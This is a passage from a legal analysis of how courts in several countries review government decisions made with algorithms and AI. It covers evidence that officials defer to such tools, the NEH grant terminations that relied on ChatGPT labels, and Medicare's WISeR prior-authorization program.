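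The present standard is lenient, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court held that the authority initially decides what to investigate and how far. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that relevant information becomes more important as the authority's discretion widens. This would help Keller less than a visa applicant, because her claim depended on a fixed income limit.

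Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks this standard may be too weak when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He proposes closer review where the technology endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that courts can keep the existing threshold, because once an authority relies substantially on a tool, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

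The two positions would often lead to the same result. An agency that had never tested its model would probably lose under either. They differ when an agency has done some testing but not enough. Suppose Keller's agency had a contractor's report showing good accuracy overall, with no separate figures for people who share a name with another claimant. Under the existing standard, a judge could easily find that a reasonable agency might have been satisfied with the report. Craig's more searching review would let the judge ask why nobody checked an obvious source of error. His approach offers more protection against flaws of this kind, which are probably more common than a complete failure to test, but it requires judges to assess technical evidence, which they may not be well equipped to do.

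### Australia: a letter without a decision

Australian federal courts have asked whether there can be a decision at all if no person reached a conclusion. The leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), involved a software template for producing letters rather than AI.

A taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. An officer at the Australian Taxation Office entered some details into a template, which generated a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest. The taxpayer paid. The office later said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never agreed to cancel the rest of the interest.

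Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but no official had concluded that the taxpayer could stop paying interest, so there was no decision to enforce.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to change with the way agencies work, now that computers can handle part or all of the process without human thought. He was also concerned about people who arrange their affairs around an official letter. If the agency can later show that nobody had made up their mind, recipients cannot know which letters to trust.

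The majority's test was workable for a mistaken letter but is poorly suited to automated government. Applied literally, it would make a refusal harder to challenge as a decision the more fully an agency automated it. Parliament has avoided this problem in some programs. Australia's social security legislation, for instance, allows the department's head to use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as that official's own. Claimants can also seek constitutional remedies against federal officers, which don't require a "decision" under the judicial review statute.

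Reform has been slow. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. A narrower privacy law passed that year requires organizations, from December 10, 2026, to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially and directly contributes to. This disclosure duty also covers recommendations, but it does not change the *Pintarich* test.

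### Keller's case under each test

Suppose Keller's claim arises in each of these places, and caseworkers refuse 98 percent of claimants who score above 0.70. In the original version of her case, the caseworker reads the suggestion to refuse the claim and clicks "approve." In another version, the caseworker calls Keller, compares her pay slips with the wage records and still refuses the claim. In a third version, the software sends the refusal without anyone looking at it.

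| Test | Caseworker only clicks | Caseworker checks and refuses | Software refuses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: final agency action | Refusal is final; a court can review the score with it | Refusal is final, but an error in the score may be harmless | Refusal is final once sent |
| EU: Article 22 | Score is probably a decision, unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably outside Article 22, unless the score still decides most cases | Refusal is an automated decision, unlawful unless an exception applies |
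| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards probably apply | Safeguards probably do not apply | Safeguards apply |
| UK: *Tameside* | Good argument that the agency inquired too little | Weaker argument, because the caseworker checked the facts | Depends on what the agency knew about the tool |
| Australia: *Pintarich* | Probably a decision, since the caseworker reached a conclusion, however quickly | A decision | Possibly no decision, unless a statute treats it as one |

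The 98 percent figure matters most in the EU, where it could make the score unlawful by itself, and a regulator could then stop the agency from scoring anyone. An American court would review the refusal whether caseworkers followed the score in 98 percent of cases or in 40 percent. In the US, the figure would matter mainly if Keller challenged the cut-off as a binding rule.

European law is more generous only in some respects. If a benefits statute authorizes the scoring and contains suitable safeguards, Keller loses her objection under Article 22, and she still needs an administrative appeal or a court to reverse the refusal. Her case is also harder because a caseworker checks her pay slips. Under the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's reasoning, checking one file carefully would not help the agency much if the score decided nearly all the others, but the judges in 2025 gave great weight to what advisers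 had the power to do. An agency with good guidelines and a 98 percent refusal rate could cite either Austrian ruling in its support.

The tests again give different results if a flag delays Keller's claim for eight months and the agency then pays. In the US, she would have no final refusal to challenge. Under the EU and UK rules, she would not need a refusal if the flag itself was a decision with a "similarly significant" effect on her. Eight months without income could qualify, but she would have to show that the flag, rather than a staff shortage, caused the delay.

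## How to show whether officials follow a tool

Ruth Keller's agency can say that its caseworkers are free to reject the software's suggestions. A challenger who argues that the 0.70 cut-off is a binding rule, or that the score was itself the decision under EU law, usually has to answer that defense by showing what officials do with the score. The evidence can come from how the agency organizes the work or from figures on past decisions, and either can mislead.

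### Signs of reliance inside an agency

Workload can discourage an official from disagreeing with a tool even when she is free to do so. Suppose no rule requires Keller's caseworker to follow the score, but she has to finish 60 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. She can accept a suggested refusal with one click, because the software has already drafted the letter, and she never has to explain an acceptance. If she approves the claim instead, she has to write a new letter and explain the departure to a supervisor, which takes 12 minutes and puts her behind schedule.

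Her access to the facts matters too. If her screen shows the 0.81 but not the wage records, she can't discover that the records belong to another Ruth Keller, however careful she is.

| Evidence | What suggests that the tool is binding in practice | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and override rates | Officials rarely depart, or depart only to correct bad data | Case data, internal audits |
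| Time per case | Less time than an official needs to read the file | System logs, staffing figures |
| Default settings | The suggested result goes through unless someone changes it | Screenshots, the contractor's specifications |
| Duty to give reasons | Officials must justify departures but not acceptances | Manuals, the software's forms and warnings |
| Performance targets | Quotas leave no time to disagree, or managers rate staff on agreement | Performance plans, managers' emails |
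| Training manuals | Trainers tell staff to follow the score or warn them about departing | Public-records requests, leaked copies |
| Access to the facts | Staff see the score but not the documents behind it | User permissions, testimony from officials |

A claimant can ask for manuals, contracts and summary statistics under the Freedom of Information Act before suing. They are more likely to get logs and emails through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But courts seldom allow discovery in APA cases, because they normally judge a decision on the agency's record.

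Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own. An official may spend two minutes on a claim because it is obviously ineligible, and staff may ignore a manual that tells them to follow the score. The case is stronger when several kinds of evidence support it, for example when overrides are rare, each override requires a written explanation, and the daily quota leaves no time to write one.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

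The agreement rate is often the easiest figure to obtain and the easiest to misread. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 2,000 cases, and officials refuse 1,940 of them, or 97 percent. If they would have refused 1,500 of those cases without the tool, it changed about 440 outcomes. If they would have refused 1,920 anyway, it changed about 20. A court can't tell from the agreement rate which is true, because the rate is 97 percent in both cases.

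People also agree with good advice from other people. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, describes how the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, normally awards grants. Outside experts review each proposal, then staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. A senior NEH official testified that chairs follow the council in over nine cases out of ten because they have confidence in the experts' reviews. That figure doesn't show that the council is making the decisions instead of the chair.

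A tool can also bind officials without influencing many of their decisions. If Keller's agency forbids caseworkers to question the score, they are bound by it even if they would have refused 1,920 of the 2,000 claims on their own. The number of outcomes the tool changed is better evidence of what it caused, including a particular group's losses. To show that a cut-off is a rule, a claimant also needs to know why officials departed from it in the other 60 cases. The D.C. Circuit asked the same question about the FCC's penalty schedule.

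### Estimating what officials would have done alone

The most reliable method is to hide the tool's output from officials in a random set of cases. Engstrom and Ho (2020) call this "prospective benchmarking" in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. An agency that adopts a tool would keep deciding some randomly chosen cases without it and compare the results with those of cases decided with the tool. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, software that flags errors in draft disability decisions, for a random set of cases.

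Suppose the software in Keller's agency hides its score and suggestion in 400 of the 2,000 cases, chosen at random. Officials refuse 300 of those 400 (75 percent) and 1,552 of the other 1,600 (97 percent). Because the cases were chosen at random, the tool probably explains most of the 22-point gap. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is likely between about 18 and 26 points. That range means roughly 350 to 530 changed outcomes if officials saw the suggestion in all 2,000 cases.

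The random choice is essential. The Social Security Administration compared error rates and processing times between branches that had volunteered to use software to group similar cases and branches that had refused. Engstrom and Ho object that the volunteering branches may have had more committed managers, who could have improved the results without any software.

Engstrom and Ho also concede several weaknesses in their proposal. Officials who have used a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, even when it is switched off, so decisions made with and without it would look more alike than they should. They suggest including reviewers who learned the work before the tool arrived. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might try unusually hard to beat the software, while those who like it might copy what they expect it to produce. And if the tool works well, people whose cases are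 randomly chosen to be decided without it lose its benefit.

The larger obstacle is that agencies have little incentive to look for failures. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the President could require benchmarking, or that courts could treat decisions made with untested AI as arbitrary. Relying on courts would help only claimants who had already met the finality test. A person suing over one refusal also can't create the random set of cases needed for benchmarking if the agency never kept one.

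A comparison of claims just below and just above a cut-off can use existing records. If the cut-off is 0.70, a claim that scores 0.69 should be very similar to one that scores 0.71, but only the second gets the label "likely ineligible," a suggested refusal and a draft letter. If officials refuse 60 percent of claims just below the cut-off and 92 percent of those just above it, the label, suggestion and letter together probably cause the 32-point difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of having a letter ready to send. It also fails if something else changes at 0.70, such as the seniority of the official, or if staff can adjust scores to move claims across the cut-off.

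The result applies only near the cut-off. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) notes this limit in earlier studies of this kind. Officials may defer to the label on borderline claims but would have refused nearly everyone above 0.95 without it. Borderline claims are still the most relevant to a challenge to the cut-off itself.

Planted errors test only whether officials catch bad advice. A tester takes files of people who clearly qualify, attaches a recommendation to refuse, and counts how often officials accept it. If they accept the recommendation in 41 of 50 files, the acceptance rate is 82 percent. With only 50 files, that estimate is rough. A 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 69 to 90 percent.

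Officials might have made some of those 41 mistakes without the tool. If similar officials wrongly refuse 12 of the same 50 files with no recommendation attached, the bad advice accounts for about 29 of the errors. The files must also contain enough information for a careful reader to notice the mistake. An agency should use closed cases or stop the letters before they go out, so that the test doesn't deny benefits to real people. Officials who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result may understate how much they usually rely on the tool.

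### Overrides in Polish job centers

Poland collected unusually detailed figures on a tool that officials could formally override. From 2014 to 2019, job centers had to sort every unemployed person into one of three "profiles" of employability. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the software as a simple points system, not a machine-learning model. It scored answers to 24 questions from 0 to 8 points each, and a total above 59 put the person in the third profile. About a third of unemployed people were placed in that profile, and in practice they could not get most forms of training or job support.

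Counselors could change the tool's result, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports ministry data showing that they did so for only 0.58 percent of profiles. Yet 49.3 percent of counselors had changed at least one. Many evidently knew they could change results and were willing to, so ignorance can't explain why they did it so rarely.

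The working conditions offer a better explanation. Counselors who changed a profile, unlike those who accepted it, had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded all such changes. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counselor. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher who had studied the system, attributes the low override rate mainly to lack of time, and partly to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

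Staff don't seem to have followed the tool because they trusted it. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 percent of job centers called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. An agency would have been wrong to cite how often staff followed the tool as proof that they found its scores accurate.

But the figures also understate how much counselors decided for themselves, because they controlled 16 of the 24 answers. They asked open questions, then chose from a list of answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. The 22 options for obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counselors chose "too much competition" for a homeless client, while others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the original score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*,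 found that staff worked around the algorithm in this way without openly correcting it.

If a claimant relied only on the 99.4 percent agreement rate, the agency could reply that its counselors had shaped the score before the software produced it. That would weaken the argument that the software made the decision, though it would hardly reassure someone who never saw which answers the counselor had ticked. It would also make it unreliable to compare people just above and just below the 59-point cut-off, because counselors could have pushed people they had already judged unemployable above it. A cluster of scores just above 59 would be a warning sign of this.

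Practice also differed between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result decided the outcome in many areas, while elsewhere it was only part of a wider assessment. A national average would hide that difference, so a claimant should ask for figures from the office that handled the case.

Much of this evidence became public against the ministry's wishes. An online journal published the leaked questionnaire and staff manual, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for the scoring rules.

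### A child-welfare trial in Colorado

In a large Colorado county, Grimon and Mills ran the kind of test Engstrom and Ho had proposed. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. A machine-learning tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare services. A higher score meant a greater predicted chance that the child would be placed in foster care within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see, in cases involving 4,681 children.

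Teams that could see the scores investigated high-scoring children about as often as teams that could not, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. Anyone who calculated an agreement rate by treating a high score as a recommendation to investigate would have concluded that the workers ignored the tool.

But the scores did affect outcomes for children. Children whose scores were visible went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although that estimate was not quite statistically significant. A broader index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, also fell, and that result was statistically significant. Judging from the teams' notes, this may be because workers already had a summary of the family's history and so spent more of the discussion on what had changed at home and on the new allegation.

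In the trial, teams without the tool were also about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the rates were similar. This finding is tentative because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

These results are good evidence that officials can use a score without letting it determine their decision, but the conditions were favorable. The score came with no suggested decision and no draft letter. Workers heard the full allegation, which the software did not use, and managers had trained them not to decide by the score alone. The workers decided in groups and had to agree unanimously. Keller's caseworker decided alone and was given a suggested refusal, so an agency that cited the Colorado trial in Keller's case would have to explain why the caseworker would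 behave like those teams.

### Research for and against automatic deference

Earlier research was much more pessimistic. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most studies suggest people can't reliably provide this oversight. He also thought such policies could do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a bad tool by pointing to the person in charge of checking it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

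One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly checking it. But Grimon and Mills cite several studies in which people made the opposite mistake and overrode algorithms they should have followed, sometimes in ways that reinforced existing biases. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that officials are reviewing recommendations carefully.

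Green's conclusion and the Colorado results can be reconciled. Green asked whether a general requirement for human oversight protects people, and such a requirement may well fail if it ignores workload and training. The Colorado county had dealt with several of those problems before the trial started. Together, the two sources suggest that a judge should not assume, just because an official is involved, that the official either defers to the tool or decides independently.

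Under current US law, the claimant usually has to prove that officials relied on an algorithm, using documents that the agency holds. Green's remedy would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight worked and get public approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. But this would also delay tools like the one in Colorado, whose benefits the researchers could measure only by using it on real cases.

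### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the federal government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, had drawn up the lists of grants to cut. The lawsuits that followed show how much a court can learn about officials' reliance on a tool by looking beyond the documents an agency volunteers.

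NEH staff had rated the grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that presidential orders had targeted. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then pasted short descriptions of grants that the staff had rated "not applicable" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

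The answers were often absurd. ChatGPT applied the label to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation restated the project's subject and ended in "#DEI" without connecting the two. It also applied the label to a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts. Fox added the answers to the spreadsheets that he and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, used to choose which grants to terminate.

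Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step." McMahon rejected this for reasons that match several entries in the table above. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's label. The two men had not read the grant applications, so they had little to check the labels against. McMahon found no evidence that they had checked whether the explanations made sense, and concluded that they had adopted them "wholesale."

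An official's formal power to refuse was not enough to win the government's case either. The government maintained that NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had made the final decision, and the termination letters carried his name. But DOGE staff had written and sent the letters, and McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On April 1 he asked Fox to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, and added that "it's your decision." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. The President's legal power to refuse was decisive in *Franklin* and *Dalton*, but an agency that relies on those cases can face evidence that its own nominal decision-maker had no real say.

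The administrative record that the government first gave the court contained almost none of this. Its 27 documents did not mention keyword searches, automated processes or AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that this could not be the whole record, because nothing in it explained who had selected the grants or how. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Cavanaugh and Fox under oath in January 2026, and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, lists the transcripts among its published exhibits.

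On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Finality was not the difficult issue, since ending a grant plainly has legal consequences. The evidence of reliance on the software mattered because it showed who had made the decisions and why. McMahon would not let the government shift responsibility to the software, which she called its "chosen instrument."

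The evidence was weaker on what would have happened without ChatGPT. On March 12, the day he first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the previous administration. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate," and only about 40 of that administration's grants survived. Fox and Cavanaugh might well have ended many of the others without ChatGPT's labels. The plaintiffs did not need to rule that out, because the officials had adopted the labels as their own reasons, which were unconstitutional. A benefits claimant who argues that a score changed her result would have to come closer to showing what the caseworker would have done without it.

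## Benefits: coverage reviews and eligibility checks

Since January 2026, technology companies have used AI tools to review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments in six states. Medicare is the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the review program WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. CMS has published instructions for almost every step, so a claimant can trace who decides what.

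CMS announced the program in a July 2025 notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The program is a six-year test in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one vendor for each state. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, including steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors in traditional Medicare had seldom needed permission before treating a patient. But private Medicare plans often require it, and some told CMS that their software approved requests almost instantly when the coverage rules were clear.

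### From the doctor's request to the denied claim

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The doctor can ask for approval first, either from the vendor or from the Medicare contractor, a private company that processes claims for the region. The contractor forwards any request it receives to the vendor.

The vendor's software and staff compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules before the vendor refuses it. An approval, called a "provisional affirmation," lasts 120 days. A refusal is called a "non-affirmation." CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

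The refusal letter must explain the decision and tell the doctor how to resubmit the request, which the doctor may do any number of times. When resubmitting, the doctor can also ask to discuss the case with one of the vendor's clinicians. The letter must also say that the doctor may give the injection anyway and bill Medicare, but that Medicare will deny the claim.

That denial is automatic. In its orders to contractors, *Implementation of Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Prior Authorization* (2025), CMS says that they "shall deny" claims with a non-affirmation on file, and these claims don't get another medical review first. Contractors may deny a claim that the vendor approved if new information comes to light, but they have no matching power to pay one that the vendor refused.

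A doctor can also treat the patient without asking for approval first. The contractor then holds the claim while the vendor requests the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. The vendor decides whether Medicare should pay, and the contractor follows that decision.

| Step | Has the agency finished deciding? | Does the step have legal consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor requests approval | No | No |
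| Software suggests refusal | No, because a clinician must still review the request | No |
| Clinician confirms and vendor issues a non-affirmation | Disputed, because the doctor can resubmit | Probably, because the contractor must deny a later claim |
| Doctor treats the patient and bills Medicare | No | No, but the claim makes an appeal possible |
| Contractor denies the claim | Yes, unless someone appeals, but Medicare law requires an appeal before a lawsuit | Yes, Medicare does not pay |
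| Patient or doctor loses the last agency appeal | Yes | Yes, and a court can review the denial |

### Why a non-affirmation is hard to challenge

A patient cannot appeal a non-affirmation within Medicare. In its 2025 notice, CMS calls the later denial of the claim the "initial determination," the first decision that can be appealed. Noridian, the contractor for Arizona and Washington, writes in its newsletter *WISeR Connection* (2026) that appeals are "only allowed on denied claims." This follows the general Medicare regulation, *Initial determinations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, under which a contractor makes the initial determination after someone files a claim. In an earlier rule on medical equipment, CMS listed prior authorization decisions among those that nobody can appeal.

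A non-affirmation may meet the finality test even though it can't be appealed within the agency. Its legal consequences look stronger than those of the advice in *Bennett*, which the Bureau of Reclamation could reject at some legal risk. A Medicare contractor can't reject a non-affirmation, so the President's power to say no in *Franklin* and *Dalton* has no equivalent here. CMS could answer that a non-affirmation doesn't stop anyone from giving or receiving treatment, or affect payment until a doctor files a claim.

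Unlimited resubmission makes it harder to show that the agency has finished deciding. In *Sackett*, EPA's invitation to discuss its order did not entitle the couple to further review. A WISeR vendor, by contrast, must accept each resubmission and arrange a conversation with a clinician if the doctor asks. A court would probably call the refusal tentative while a resubmission is pending.

The position is less clear once the doctor stops resubmitting the request. If a standing offer to look again prevented finality, any agency could keep its refusals out of court permanently by making one. Under section 704, the chance to ask again does not normally prevent finality, so there is a good argument that a non-affirmation becomes the vendor's settled answer when nobody resubmits. The patient can't control when that happens, because only the doctor or medical supplier can resubmit, and the patient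 only gets a copy of the letter.

Patients who can't risk paying for the treatment themselves have the least access to review. They go without the injection, so the doctor files no claim and the contractor issues no denial for them to appeal. The vendor can still earn a payment for the refusal, because CMS's payment rules do not require that anyone billed for the treatment.

### Why claimants must usually appeal first

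Medicare patients also face the Social Security Act's limits on lawsuits, which can matter more than finality under the APA. The Act lets Medicare and Social Security claimants sue after a final decision "made after a hearing" and mostly closes other routes to court. Ruth Keller might be able to skip her agency's appeal under the APA, but if her benefit came from the Social Security Administration, she would normally have to finish its appeals before suing.

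A denied Medicare claim has four levels of appeal before court. The contractor that denied the claim looks at it again, then a separate contractor reviews it, then an administrative law judge holds a hearing, and finally the Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's ruling. The claimant can then sue if the amount in dispute meets a minimum, currently just under $2,000. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out a similar sequence for disputes over whether someone is entitled to Medicare.

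Requiring claimants to complete these steps, known as exhaustion, lets an agency correct its own mistakes and gives a court a full record to review. This makes sense for many WISeR disputes, where the problem may be a missing scan or an incomplete form. It works less well when a claimant objects to the software. An administrative law judge can order payment for the injection without examining how the vendor's tool works. The patient then has no reason to sue, and the tool can go on producing the same error for other patients.

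Courts make several exceptions:

- In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let a man whose disability benefits had stopped argue that the government owed him a hearing beforehand, although he had not finished his appeals. His argument was separate from whether he was disabled, and later payment might not repair the harm from losing the money in the meantime. He still had to have made a claim to the agency, a requirement that courts cannot waive.
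- In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), Social Security officials had secretly presumed that many people with severe mental illness could do unskilled work. The Court excused claimants who had not finished their appeals, partly because they could not have known about the policy. This is the most useful precedent for someone harmed by a hidden cut-off.
- In *Shalala v. Illinois Council* (2000), the Court recognized an exception where the special route would mean no review at all. Delay and hardship alone are not enough.
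- Medicare claimants can also ask to skip the remaining levels if their case depends on a legal question that the agency's reviewers have no power to decide.

*Heckler v. Ringer* (1984) is a serious obstacle for a patient who can't afford treatment after a non-affirmation, even though the exception for cases with no review at all seems to fit. Medicare refused to cover an operation that Freeman Ringer wanted for a breathing disorder, and he said he could not pay for it himself. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue because he had not had the operation and filed a claim. *Illinois Council* does not help a patient like Ringer much, because a patient who can pay in advance can still get the policy reviewed. A patient who gets a non-affirmation would have to show that WISeR differs from the policy in *Ringer*, perhaps because the vendor had already decided the individual case.

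With state benefits, by contrast, people can usually sue state officials under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, without finishing state appeals. Claimants used that law to challenge Idaho's formula for disability care and Michigan's automated fraud findings. In *Williams v. Reed* (2025), unemployed workers in Alabama sued over delays in processing their claims, and the state's courts said they had to complete that process before suing. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because it would have shielded the officials from any lawsuit over the delay. State courts can also be flexible about unfinished appeals, as Arkansas's supreme court was in *Ledgerwood*.

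### GAO's ruling on the WISeR notice

A challenge to the notice that created WISeR would not depend on any one patient's claim. Opponents got some help from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act covered the notice. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect, and lets Congress cancel them through a fast procedure. The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, had not sent Congress the notice.

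The department told GAO that the Act did not apply to the notice because it was guidance. It also argued that the program was voluntary and left Medicare's coverage standards unchanged. GAO rejected each argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on May 12. The Act uses the APA's definition of a "rule," which includes guidance that implements policy or describes procedure. The program was voluntary only for the vendors. Doctors in the six states could either request approval first or have their claims reviewed before payment, but they could not avoid the vendor.

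The Act exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect people outside the agency, so GAO also had to decide whether WISeR had such an effect. It found that the notice had in substance moved decisions from the contractors to the vendors. The contractors still formally approved or denied claims, but they were "bound by the determinations" of the vendors. GAO relied partly on a 1982 D.C. Circuit ruling that required public comment before the department stopped home health agencies from sending it claims directly. GAO added that the new technology and the way CMS pays the vendors could change which claims succeed.

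This reasoning would help a patient argue that a non-affirmation has legal consequences, but it does not settle whether a court can review the non-affirmation or the notice. A rule in the APA's broad sense need not be final or have the force of law. GAO also looked only at *potential* effects, because the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit rules before they take effect, and it acknowledged that the actual effects were unclear. Its opinion does not bind a judge. The Act also bars courts from reviewing an agency's failure to comply with it, and most courts have read that bar literally.

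Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets CMS run such tests, is probably the larger obstacle. It bars courts from reviewing the choice of models to test, the selection of participants, and the elements and scope of a model. A patient could still appeal a denied claim, but a direct challenge to WISeR's design would probably fail. A claim that CMS should have sought public comment might do better. In December 2020, federal judges in California and Maryland blocked a drug-pricing test under the same law because the government had skipped public comment. CMS would reply that WISeR changes only how claims are reviewed, not what Medicare covers, and that Section 1115A lets it waive many Medicare requirements.

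GAO's opinion made the fast procedure available in Congress. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that Democrats introduced resolutions to cancel the program in both chambers. On July 16, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up its version, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A House committee had earlier approved a measure to withhold the program's funding, but the final spending law did not include it. WISeR was still operating in the fall.

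### What the first months showed

CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that any recommendation against coverage will come from a licensed clinician, "not a machine." Vendors must follow this rule, but the statement doesn't show how long clinicians spend on a request or how often they reject the software's suggestion. Austria's courts wanted this kind of evidence about advisers using AMAS.

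The Texas figures are only a hint, because they cover one state for a short period. The Medicare Policy Initiative, citing the Washington Post, says that about 62 percent of requests there were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians reversed about 22 of every 38 refusals. If this was the clinician review that CMS requires before any non-affirmation, it suggests that clinicians often disagreed with the software. But if doctors had to resubmit their requests for a physician to review them, the first round of review may have been poor, or the original requests may have lacked documents. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests, but they review a different mix of treatments.

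The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has criticized the program, obtained about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 through a public-records lawsuit. By its reading, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, how many resulted from missing paperwork, or how many the vendors later reversed.

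EFF also found long delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS's target was 72 hours. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts came from a feedback form, so they can't show how common such delays were. CMS's own letters to vendors are stronger evidence that the problems went beyond a few complaints. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from January to March in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published further records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

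About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its system was not fully built or tested. According to EFF, Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. That would have protected patients from wrongful refusals, but CMS would not have received the review it was paying for.

Critics worry most about how CMS pays the vendors. For a refusal, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in the area, subtracts a discount for savings contractors were already achieving, and pays the vendor 25 percent of what remains. If the average is $10,000 and the discount is 10 percent, the vendor earns $2,250 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. A poor quality score reduces the payment by 5 or 10 percent, so the worst score would cost the vendor $225.

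CMS argues in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. The vendor loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS audits decisions and can remove a vendor from the program. These penalties are substantial if doctors resubmit or appeal, but much weaker when a patient gives up after the first letter, because no one then reverses the refusal. An audit might still catch the error, but it would not give the patient a decision to appeal.

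Under CMS's instructions, the contractor could not disagree with the vendor even after careful review by clinicians. The same would be true if the vendors used no AI.

### South Africa's automated checks

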